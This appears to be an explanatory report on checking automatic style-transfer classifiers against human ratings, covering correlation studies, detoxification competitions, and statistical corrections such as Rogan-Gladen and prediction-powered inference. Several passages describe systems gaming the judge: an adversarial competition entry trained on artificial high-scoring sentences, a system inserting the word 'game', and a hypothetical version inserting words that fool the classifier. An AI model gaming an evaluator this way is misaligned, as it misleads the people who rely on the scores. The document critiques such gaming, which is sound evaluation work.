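Researchers test a classifier's scores by having people rate the same outputs and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. Spearman correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. Researchers can calculate either one across individual outputs or across whole systems, and the two often give very different results.

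### Single outputs and whole systems

The output-level correlation shows whether the classifier and people agree about individual rewrites. For the system-level correlation, researchers first average the scores of each system's outputs, then check whether the systems that the classifier scores highly also get high scores from people.

Averaging removes random mistakes. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.70 for every system. If half of all outputs are good, its verdicts correlate with the truth at only 0.40. But a system with true transfer rate θ has an expected score of p = 0.30 + 0.40θ, so true rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% give expected scores of 38%, 46%, 54% and 62%. With enough outputs from each system, the system-level correlation is close to 1.

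Averaging does not remove mistakes that favour one system. Suppose that 70% of system A's outputs and 60% of system B's are truly in the target style. The classifier accepts 90% of these outputs from both systems, but it also accepts 5% of A's failures and 30% of B's, perhaps because B pastes in typical words of the target style. A then scores 64.5% and B scores 66%. The classifier labels about 87% of the outputs correctly but ranks the two systems in the wrong order.

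A reader of a results table needs system-level agreement, but a developer who uses the classifier to pick the best of several candidates, or as a reward in training, needs agreement on single outputs.

### Sentiment and image captions

In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, Li and colleagues compared seven systems on three tasks: changing the sentiment of Yelp reviews, doing the same for Amazon reviews, and making factual image captions romantic or humorous. For each task, crowd workers rated the outputs for 400 examples on grammar, content and match with the target style, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The same worker rated every system's output for a given sentence. The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM trained on the same data as the systems.

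The table gives the average human rating for style and the share of outputs that the classifier accepted.

| System | Yelp: people | Yelp: classifier | Amazon: people | Amazon: classifier | Captions: people | Captions: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 3.5 | 73.7% | 2.9 | 74.1% | 3.2 | 74.3% |
| Style embedding | 2.1 | 8.7% | 2.8 | 43.3% | 3.0 | 54.7% |
| Multi-decoder | 3.0 | 47.6% | 2.8 | 68.3% | 3.2 | 68.5% |
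| RetrieveOnly | 4.2 | 95.4% | 3.1 | 70.3% | 3.8 | 95.5% |
| Template | 3.9 | 81.7% | 3.1 | 68.7% | 3.5 | 92.5% |
| Delete only | 3.9 | 85.7% | 3.2 | 45.6% | 3.5 | 83.0% |
| Delete/Retrieve | 4.0 | 88.7% | 3.4 | 48.0% | 3.9 | 96.8% |
| Human rewrites | 4.5 | – | 3.7 | – | 4.0 | – |

On Yelp and the captions, the classifier and people ranked the seven systems in the same order, apart from ties in the human ratings (Spearman correlations of 0.991 and 0.982). On Amazon the correlation was −0.036, so the classifier's ranking was no better than a random one. The classifier gave its highest score to the cross-aligned autoencoder, which people ranked fifth, and ranked people's favourite, Delete/Retrieve, fifth.

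The Amazon systems were closer together in the human ratings (2.8 to 3.4) than the Yelp systems (2.1 to 4.2), which makes them harder to rank. This is probably not the whole explanation, because half a point is a large difference between averages over 400 outputs. Li and colleagues read the Amazon outputs and found that reviews of some kinds of product are nearly all positive or nearly all negative. A good rewrite is often a negative review of a product that people usually praise, and the classifier is unreliable on such sentences. A later system exploited the same weakness by inserting the word "game".

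Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.810 for all three datasets together. This figure obscures the failure on Amazon. It is also hard to interpret because, as they note, raters judge a sentence largely relative to the others shown with it, so ratings from different datasets are not directly comparable.

### Formality

Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) studied formality in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*. They collected rewrites from eight published systems for 80 sentences, half formal and half informal, which gave 640 outputs. Eight highly proficient English speakers rated style, content and fluency on a scale from 0 to 100, with two people rating each output.

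The best classifier was a BERT model trained on the formality corpus from Yahoo Answers. Its system-level Pearson correlation with people was 0.97. For single outputs, Lai and colleagues used a measure based on pairs:

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

A pair of outputs is concordant if the classifier gives the higher score to the output people prefer, and discordant if it gives the higher score to the other one. The classifier's τ of 0.42 means that 71% of pairs were concordant, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The same classifier ranked the eight systems almost perfectly.

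A classifier can have a high system-level correlation with human judgement even if it mislabels many sentences. A second classifier was only 58.6% accurate on test sentences, compared with 94.4% for the first, but its system-level correlation was 0.93. It was probably too strict, because even slightly formal sentences were labelled as informal in its training data. This would lower every system's score but leave the order much the same.

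Eight systems are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 0.93 runs from about 0.65 to 0.99, so the difference between the two classifiers could easily be due to chance. The correlations also depend on how different the systems are. When Lai and colleagues kept only the best or only the worst systems, agreement on single outputs fell.

### Detoxification in Russian

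*A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) analysed a competition to detoxify 875 Russian sentences. It compared 15 sets of outputs: ten from competitors, four from baselines and one from people. For each output, 10 to 12 crowd workers said whether it contained insults or swear words. An algorithm combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable workers, and experts settled the roughly 3% of cases where its confidence was low.

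The table shows some of the results. Both columns give style scores from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every output is non-toxic.

| Outputs | Classifier | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ruT5 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial entry | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Large ruT5 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Levenshtein editor | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Human rewrites | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Basic ruT5 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.56 | 0.39 |
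| Untouched inputs | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The adversarial team added artificial sentences with very high automatic scores to its training data. Its entry came first on the competition's joint score for style, content and fluency, with 0.87, but human raters judged only 2% of its outputs acceptable on all three.

The system-level Spearman correlation for style was 0.376, slightly lower than the 0.418 for single sentences. Unlike in the formality study, averaging did not help, which suggests that many of the classifier's mistakes favoured particular systems.

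The adversarial entry only partly explains the low system-level correlation. Recalculated from the published scores without that entry, the correlation rises to 0.59, but most of this comes from three weak systems, baselines and competitors, that both the classifier and people scored low. Without those three, the correlation among the remaining eleven sets of outputs is only 0.15. This estimate is imprecise, but it fits Logacheva and colleagues' sentence-level finding that the classifier agreed most with people on two systems that simply delete or replace toxic words, and least on the adversarial entry and the human rewrites. They warn that automatic evaluation may fail to distinguish between good systems, which is where researchers most need it.

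### The TextDetox competitions

TextDetox is a series of competitions in detoxifying text in several languages. The 2024 competition covered nine languages and had both an automatic and a human ranking, with the human ranking deciding the final result (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*). The automatic score multiplied three numbers for each output: a toxicity classifier's score, similarity to the input, and overlap with a human rewrite.

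The automatic and human rankings could agree closely at the top. *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2024) came first in the automatic ranking with 0.52 and second in the human one with 0.74. These are joint scores, so they are weak evidence about the style classifier alone. The human score may be higher partly because the overlap measure penalises good rewrites for using different words from the reference.

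The human and classifier style scores also measured different things. Crowd workers compared the input and the output, shown in random order, and chose the more toxic one, while the classifier scored the output alone. In the human evaluation, an output scored 1 if workers chose the input, 0.5 if they chose neither and 0 if they chose the output. A system that removed one of two insults could therefore score 1 even though its output was still insulting, and a copy of the input would score about 0.5.

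In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) tested a revised style score against the human labels from 2024. The score uses the same classifier but also compares the output with the input and a human rewrite. An output scores 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the input, and 1 if the classifier rates it no more toxic than the human rewrite. Across individual outputs, the revised score correlated more strongly with the human labels than the old one did in every language except English. Part of the improvement probably comes from comparing the output with the input, as the human raters did.

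Comparing outputs with human rewrites also helps when a classifier gives much lower scores in one language than in another. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), which covers the same nine languages, human rewrites had an average style score of 0.86 in English but 0.37 in Hindi and 0.27 in Chinese. Other people had checked the Chinese rewrites and confirmed that they were not toxic, so the low score was probably the classifier's error. A system that scored 0.30 in Chinese would be slightly above the human average, even though the score looks very low on its own.

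The 2025 competition added six languages and adopted the revised style score, but the organisers did not collect new human ratings of the systems. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second ranking produced by language models. For style and content, the organisers used a model they had fine-tuned on human labels from the 2024 competition and the earlier Russian one. Because both 2025 rankings were automatic, agreement between them could not show whether people would rank the new systems the same way.

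### What the raters were asked and how often they agreed

These studies define success differently. The Russian raters gave a yes-or-no answer about each output, the TextDetox raters compared it with the input, and the formality raters placed it on a scale. Only the yes-or-no answers directly give a true transfer rate. Scale ratings need a cut-off first, and comparisons with the input measure improvement.

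Raters also disagree with one another. In the formality study, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same output was 0.86 for content but only 0.52 for style. The classifier's correlation with the average of the two style ratings was 0.67. If the raters were equally reliable, its correlation with a single rater would be about 0.58, so the classifier agreed with a rater about as well as another rater did. Averaging more human ratings would reduce their random errors, but rerunning the classifier would not help because it would repeat the same mistakes.

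The Russian raters agreed more about style than about content or fluency. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, was 0.52 for style, and experts reached only 0.58. People can disagree about whether a sentence contains an insult, even though that is a more concrete question than how formal it is. Logacheva and colleagues found that labels from three workers were wrong about 10% of the time, while labels from ten were wrong at most 3%. With three workers per output, some of a classifier's apparent errors would be errors in the human labels.

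Even human rewrites don't get perfect scores from human raters. Li and colleagues' raters gave them 4.5 out of 5 for style on Yelp but only 3.7 on Amazon. Li and colleagues counted a rewrite as successful if it scored 4 or 5 on style, content and grammar, and 75% of the human rewrites on Yelp succeeded but only 44% on Amazon. So some of a classifier's rejections of human rewrites on Amazon are probably correct. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* likewise notes that human detoxifications may not be completely non-toxic. Before using human rewrites to estimate a judge's sensitivity, evaluators should have other people label them.

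### One judge and two panels

Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the panel measures something other than what the evaluator wants to know. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows this for summaries of news articles, not style transfer. It uses 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for 100 articles. Two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowd workers, had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

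A large language model rated the same summaries. Its correlation with the experts' average was 0.43 to 0.61, depending on which quality it rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers' average. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowd workers never exceeded 0.053.

The crowd workers were consistent with one another. Each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the experts' average predicted the crowd's average no better than the judge did. Which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings and about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings were therefore no use for ranking the systems, and depended more on which article was being summarized.

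Narayanan tested only one dataset and could not identify the cause of the gap between the expert and crowd panels. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. The result therefore does not show that crowd workers are worse raters, and the gap could be much smaller in style transfer.

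The true transfer rate must be defined for a particular panel and judging procedure. If one panel would accept 60% of a system's outputs and another 80%, a style accuracy of 70% is too high for the first panel and too low for the second. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity also change with the panel, because they depend on which outputs the panel accepts.

Gero and colleagues' literary experiment shows how this can happen in style transfer. In one version, they tried to reduce the influence of subject matter by telling their literature students a sentence's original genre and asking which of the other two it was meant to imitate. The students were right 48% to 54% of the time, about the same as guessing. Readers who could ignore subject matter might have done better, and the same outputs would then have a higher transfer rate.

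### Whether a moderate correlation is enough for development

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and developers may want to compare dozens of versions of a system. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that automatic measures are "useful for model development" even though they cannot replace human evaluation. A classifier that usually identifies a good version could save a lot of work, even if its scores are inaccurate.

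On Yelp and the captions, a developer who chose the system with the highest classifier score would have lost nothing on style, because people also rated that system highest. In the Russian competition, the developer would have chosen the fine-tuned ruT5, which people scored at 0.80, only 0.02 below the best system. On Amazon, the developer would have chosen the cross-aligned autoencoder. Only 7% of its outputs succeeded on all three criteria, compared with 29% for Delete/Retrieve.

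The argument therefore holds in three cases out of four, but it nearly failed in one of the three, because the adversarial entry was only 0.01 behind the fine-tuned ruT5 on the classifier's score, and people scored it at 0.25. The size of the correlation did not predict the loss either, since the Russian competition had a low correlation and a good outcome.

Ranking is also harder during development than in these tests, because successive versions of one system usually differ less than systems from different teams do. The weak correlation among the better Russian systems suggests that a classifier may be little help in choosing between similar versions. It is more useful for catching gross failures, such as a version that mostly copies its input. Before using it for finer choices, developers should have people rate outputs from several versions on the same dataset and check that the classifier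 ranks those versions in roughly the same order. They should repeat the check if they start training the system to improve its classifier score.

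## Correcting a score with human labels

Labelled outputs used to check whether a judge ranks systems correctly can also be used to correct its scores. If people label a small random sample of a system's outputs, they can use the judge's mistakes on that sample to estimate how far off its score is for the rest.

More verdicts from the judge would not remove its bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared pairs of machine translation systems using only a language model's scores, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. A small human sample is unbiased but imprecise. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) includes an invented example in which 100 labels give a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 82%.

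Like on-output validation, the correction uses a random sample of outputs from the system under evaluation, which people label without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator runs the frozen judge on this sample to estimate q1 and q0, and on the system's other outputs to get the score, p. The evaluator then computes the corrected rate, with an interval that allows for chance variation in both sets of outputs.

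Suppose that a judge accepts 755 of 1,000 outputs, so p = 0.755, and that people label 200 further outputs from the same system:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in the target style | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| Truly not in the target style | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| All labelled outputs | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The estimated sensitivity is q1 = 133/140 = 0.95 and the estimated specificity is q0 = 42/60 = 0.70.

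### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the oldest of these corrections in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It is the score equation solved for the true rate, with estimates in place of the unknown error rates:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.455/0.65 = 0.70. The raw score of 75.5% was therefore about 5.5 points too high.

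The corrected rate is less certain than the raw score because it depends on three estimates instead of one. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

Var(θ) = [p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)²·q0(1−q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1−q1)/m1] / (q0+q1−1)²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge scored, m1 is the number of labelled outputs truly in the target style, and m0 is the number that are not. The three terms in the numerator are 0.000185 for the score, 0.000315 for the specificity and 0.000166 for the sensitivity. The specificity contributes the most because its estimate comes from only 60 outputs. Dividing the sum by 0.65² gives a variance of 0.00158, so the standard error is 4.0 points and the 95% interval is 62.2% to 77.8%.

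For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly different interval. They add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to each class of labelled outputs, make a similar adjustment to p, and shift the interval's centre a little. In the example, this gives an interval of 61.7% to 77.6%. With 200 labels, this interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time in the simulations where the interval around the raw score almost never did.

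They also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two classes. The interval is shortest when

m0 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√κ·m1, where κ = (1−q0)/(1−q1)

The rule assigns more labels to the class on which the judge errs more often and to the class that is more common among the outputs. It assumes that the judge is fairly accurate, and it requires rough error rates, which Lee and colleagues suggest getting from a pilot of about ten labels per class. In the example, κ is 6 and the best split of 200 labels is about 111 successful rewrites and 89 failed ones, which would reduce the half-width from 7.8 points to 7.4.

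This is rarely worth the trouble for style transfer. An evaluator has to label outputs to learn which ones are failures, so finding 89 failures would take about 300 random outputs when 30% of outputs fail. With those 300 labels, the evaluator could estimate the score without the judge, with an interval of ±5.2 points. The rule is more useful when labelled texts already exist and the evaluator only has to run the judge on them.

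### When the human labels do better alone

The 200 human labels also give an estimate without the judge. People accepted 140 of the 200 outputs, or 70%, with an interval half-width of 6.4 points. The Rogan-Gladen interval is wider, even though it uses the same labels and 1,000 more outputs.

The estimator is less precise because it uses the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the share of that sample in the target style, 70%, which is direct evidence about the quantity being estimated. It then divides by Youden's J, here 0.65, which makes every error in the numerator about half again as large. Scoring more outputs helps only a little, because the half-width would still be 6.6 points with an unlimited number.

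Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the Rogan-Gladen estimate beats the human labels. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and the judge scores an unlimited number of outputs, the true rate has to lie within

1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q−1)²))

When q is below 0.854, the expression under the root is negative, so the human labels are always more precise. A judge with q = 0.90 is more precise than the human labels for true rates between about 17% and 83%, and one with q = 0.95 for rates between about 6% and 94%. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and none met the condition, though a fairly small model did on an easier benchmark.

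Correcting a score removes its bias, but the corrected score can be less precise than an estimate made directly from the human labels used for the correction. Anyone who reports a Rogan-Gladen estimate should also compute the confidence interval from the human labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. The version called PPI++, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced, estimates the true rate as

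θ = h + λ·(p − p_L)

Here h is the share of labelled outputs that people accept, p_L is the share of the same outputs that the judge accepts, and p is the share of unlabelled outputs that the judge accepts. If p is higher than p_L, the labelled sample was probably a little worse than average by chance, so the formula raises the human estimate. The judge's bias affects p and p_L equally, so it cancels out.

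The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. With λ = 0, the estimate is the human one. With λ = 1, it is the original form of PPI, which takes the judge's score and subtracts its average error on the labelled sample. The value that minimises the variance is

λ = n/(n+m) × (share of accepted outputs that are truly good − share of rejected outputs that are truly good)

where m is the number of labelled outputs. In the example, 133 of the 151 accepted outputs are good (88.1%), as are 7 of the 49 rejected ones (14.3%). The difference is 0.738, and multiplying it by 1,000/1,200 gives λ = 0.61. A useless judge would have the same share of good outputs among those it accepts and those it rejects, so λ would be 0 and the method would fall back on the human labels.

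In the example, the judge accepts 75.5% of both sets of outputs, so the adjustment is zero and PPI++ also gives 70%. If the judge had accepted 78% of the 1,000 outputs, PPI++ would give 0.70 + 0.61 × 0.025 = 71.5%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would rise further, to 73.8%.

The variance of PPI++ is

Var(θ) = θ(1−θ)/m × [1 − ρ²·n/(n+m)]

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The part before the brackets is the variance of the human estimate, and the part inside is the fraction that remains once the judge helps. With ρ² = 0.48, that fraction is 0.60 and the half-width is 4.9 points.

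| Method | Estimate | Half-width of 95% interval | Half-width with unlimited judged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 75.5% | 2.7 points | 0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70% | 7.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 70% | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 70% | 5.5 points | 4.8 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.61) | 70% | 4.9 points | 4.6 points |

The raw score has the narrowest interval and is the only one that excludes 70%.

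The Rogan-Gladen estimate still contains useful information. A weighted average of 60% human estimate and 40% Rogan-Gladen estimate also has a half-width of 4.9 points. PPI++ in effect computes this average, which is why it is more precise than either estimate alone.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that PPI++ stays valid even when the judge is poor, and that in large samples using the judge never makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it. These guarantees are weaker in small samples. Gao and colleagues found in simulations that, with few labels, tests based on PPI++ can too often report differences that do not exist. They also relay a warning that the interval can be too narrow if the same labels are used both to choose λ and to estimate the variance, as is usual.

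### How many labels to collect

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn the variance formula around to find the number of labels that a study needs. Let v = θ(1−θ), and let S be the largest acceptable standard error, which for a 95% interval is the desired half-width divided by 1.96. Then

m ≥ [v − S²n + √((v − S²n)² + 4S²n·v·(1−ρ²))] / (2S²)

The planner has to guess the true rate and the judge's error rates, preferably from a pilot sample. Those guesses also determine the correlation, because ρ² = θ(1−θ)J²/(p(1−p)), where J is Youden's J. For the judge and system in the example, the formula gives these numbers:

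| Desired half-width | Human labels alone | PPI++ with 1,000 judged outputs | PPI++ with 10,000 judged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 323 labels | 193 labels | 171 labels |
| 3 points | 897 labels | 634 labels | 487 labels |

Chen, Guo and Li's rule of thumb is that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², provided that it scores far more outputs than people do. The judge in the example agrees with people on 87.5% of the labelled outputs but can reduce the labels needed by at most 48%. The reduction also shrinks as systems improve. If the same judge scored a system with a true rate of 95%, ρ² would fall to 0.27, because nearly all outputs would be good and most of the judge's rejections would be mistakes.

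The number of human labels needed can be reduced further when the judge is more reliable on some outputs than on others. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the outputs into groups in advance, apply PPI++ with a separate λ in each group, and average the results weighted by group size. They prove that in large samples this is at least as precise as using a single group. For a system that transfers style in both directions, the natural groups are the two directions, because the judge's sensitivity in one is its specificity in the other.

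With only a few dozen labels, it may be worth accepting some bias to get a steadier estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labels. This prevents a few unrepresentative labels from producing absurd estimates of the judge's error rates. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the methods they compared it to, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels. A biased method makes less sense for a final evaluation with several hundred labels, because those labels are collected to remove bias.

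### The dispute over which estimator to use

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue for PPI++ over the Rogan-Gladen estimator that Lee and colleagues recommend. They prove that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no standard estimator is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. Original PPI ranks second in precision and Rogan-Gladen last, whatever the true rate, as long as the judge is imperfect but better than chance.

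In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also used real votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Each of three comparisons had between 414 and 494 votes, and they kept 10% of these, or 40 to 50 votes, as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average and contained the true rate about 90% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is too wide to be of much use for a rate that must lie between 0% and 100%.

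These conditions were hard for the Rogan-Gladen estimator because the judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, much lower than a decent style classifier should have. Lee and colleagues used other votes from the same website and obtained 95% intervals 18 to 27 points wide. But the ranking of the methods does not depend on the conditions, so PPI++ is clearly preferable on precision alone.

The argument for the Rogan-Gladen estimator is that it can use labelled outputs whose true rate differs from that of the outputs under evaluation, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI needs the two true rates to be the same, apart from chance. In their simulation, the outputs under evaluation had a true rate of 50%, while that of the labelled outputs varied from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, and Rogan-Gladen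 was not.

The running example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the 200 labels come from an older version of the system, which succeeded half the time. The judge accepts 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones from both versions. The new version has a true success rate of 70% and a score of 75.5%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 70%, but original PPI gives 63%, PPI++ with λ at 0.61 gives 58%, and the human labels alone give 50%, the old version's rate.

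Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work and compare the methods when the labelled outputs are a random sample of those under evaluation. The other paper compares them when the labelled outputs are not such a sample, so the two papers do not really contradict each other. An evaluator who has labelled a random sample of the system's own outputs should use PPI++.

With old labels, Rogan-Gladen is the better choice, but it can still give a wrong estimate. Suppose the new version has learned to insert words that make the judge more likely to accept its outputs, which lowers specificity on them from 0.70 to 0.50, and its true rate is 60%. The judge would accept 77% of its outputs, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate with the old error rates would be 72%, 12 points too high. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of a text could change the judge's error rates. Labelling a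 fresh sample avoids both problems.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan-Gladen estimator becomes useless as J approaches zero. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55, J is 0.10, so an error of one point in the score becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. If J is zero, the formula divides by zero. PPI++ is more robust because λ shrinks towards zero, but then all the precision has to come from the human labels.

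An extreme case is a judge that always gives the same verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, with an automatic check meant to flag faulty conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the quality scores a language model had given the same conversations. The Rogan-Gladen formula turns a flag rate of zero into an estimated defect rate of zero or less, whatever error rates are used.

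Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge that flags nothing gives no information about the true rate. That is right if its sensitivity could be zero, as it probably was here. If the sensitivity were known to be 20%, no flags in 100 conversations would suggest that at most about 15% were faulty. But their estimate of roughly 20% came from counting types of problem instead of conversations, so it can't be used in the formula. They also calculate that, with a sensitivity of about 20%, a flag rate of 10% would mean a true rate between 29% and 56%. Where it falls in that range depends on small differences in the assumed error rates, including a specificity that nobody had measured.

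Corrected rates can also fall below 0% or above 100%, for example when the score is above the judge's sensitivity. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0% and 100%, which is reasonable when the excess is small enough to be due to chance. Cutting off a larger excess would hide evidence that the error rates are wrong for these outputs.

A common mistake is to choose which outputs to label based on the judge's verdicts. If an evaluator wants more failures in the sample and labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs from the system in the example, about 88 of the accepted ones and 14 of the rejected ones will be good. The sensitivity then appears to be 88/102, or 86%, and the specificity 86/98, or 88%. With these values, the Rogan-Gladen formula estimates the true rate at 85%, when it is actually 70%. If the evaluator labels only accepted outputs, the apparent sensitivity is 100%,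 the apparent specificity is 0%, and the formula divides by zero.

Such a sample is still usable if each group is weighted by its share of all outputs. The judge accepts 75.5% of outputs and rejects 24.5%, so the estimate is 0.755 × 0.88 + 0.245 × 0.14, which is again 70%. Reweighting cannot correct a sample if the evaluator has dropped the outputs that people disagreed about.

Comparing p and p_L, the judge's acceptance rates on the two sets of outputs, requires no new data and can reveal an unrepresentative sample. For random samples of 1,000 and 200 outputs from the same system, the two rates should be within about 6.5 points of each other in 95% of cases. A larger gap is a reason to check how the sample was drawn before correcting the score. A small gap is only weak evidence that the sample is representative, because two quite different sets of outputs can have the same acceptance rate.

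### Unused labels in style transfer research

No style transfer paper appears to have used these corrections, although many already have the labels. *Style Transfer as Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018) had people rate outputs for 200 sentences from each dataset, 100 in each direction, and found that the ratings rose and fell with the automatic scores. In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, Li and colleagues had ratings for 400 examples per dataset. Both papers treat the human and automatic results as separate evaluations.

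Combining human ratings with classifier scores would take little extra work. Raters would need to give a yes-or-no answer on style, or the researchers would need to fix a cut-off on the rating scale in advance. The classifier would also need to score the outputs that people rated, and the paper would need to publish both labels for each output, because readers can't calculate q1, q0 or λ from an average human rating and an average classifier score.

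## Comparing two systems with the same classifier

Researchers often report style accuracy to show that a new system beats an old one. They may concede that the classifier makes mistakes but still trust the comparison, because the same classifier scored both systems. They argue that if it inflates one system's score, it also inflates the other's, so the better system still scores higher.

### When a biased classifier still ranks correctly

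This defence is right if the classifier does better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems' outputs. The difference in scores is then J times the true difference, so it has the same sign, and we don't need to know the error rates themselves. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for judges with two labels, and shows that equal error rates don't guarantee the right order on scales with three or more levels.

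Systems can stay in the same order even when judges differ greatly in strictness. *BenGER* (2026) tests language models on German law. Its stricter judges lowered the pass rates, but the order of the systems was stable under every judge.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, argue that automatic metrics are less noisy than human ratings, although they are biased and human ratings are not. In machine translation, they found that metrics were better than people at picking the better of two systems when there were few human ratings or the systems were close in quality. But this result is an average over many pairs of systems, and a metric with little noise that ranks a particular pair wrongly will keep ranking it wrongly.

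In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five language models judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Users clearly preferred one system in 23 comparisons, and the two best judges needed only 25 verdicts to pick the same system in 22 of them. In eight of the 23, it took a sample of 50 or more human votes to do the same. But the worst judge did not reliably pick the system users preferred in 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 verdicts. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, the best judges ordered 2 differently from users, and the worst ordered 15.

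### How the better system can lose

Suppose that a classifier judges 1,000 outputs from each of two systems, and that its error rates differ between them:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True transfer rate | 80% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Good outputs accepted | 760 | 765 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 80 | 15 |
| Style accuracy | 84% | 78% |

System B is five points better but scores six points lower. The difference in scores has three parts:

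p_A − p_B = J_B(θ_A − θ_B) + θ_A(q1_A − q1_B) + (1 − θ_A)(q0_B − q0_A)

The first part is the true difference multiplied by the classifier's J on system B, which is 0.80 × (−0.05), or −4 points. The second is the 4 points that A gains because the classifier recognises a larger share of A's good outputs than of B's. The third is the 6 points that A gains because the classifier also accepts a larger share of A's bad outputs. In total, A scores 6 points higher than B, even though the classifier is much better at judging B's outputs (J is 0.80 for B and 0.55 for A).

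The 95% interval for this difference is about ±3.4 points, so a significance test would confirm the wrong winner.

When two systems are close, a much smaller mismatch can hide the difference between them. Say A's true rate is 80%, B's is 82%, and the classifier's J on B is 0.80. The two systems would get the same score if the classifier had the same specificity on both but its sensitivity was two points higher on A.

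Correcting both scores with the same error rates doesn't help, because it only divides the difference by J. A's false lead grows from 6 points to 7.5 with B's error rates and to 10.9 with A's. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) reports a similar limit for recalibrating the scores that language models give to single texts. Of 17 methods, 14 significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with human judgements stayed at 0.494.

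### Why error rates differ between systems

Different systems succeed and fail in different ways. Some change the style by swapping words. In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) give examples from such systems, which they trained on Yelp reviews. One turned "their sandwiches were really tasty" into "their sandwiches were really bland", which is a good rewrite. But "they are so fresh and yummy" became "they are so bland and yummy", and "save your money & your patience" became "save your smile & your patience".

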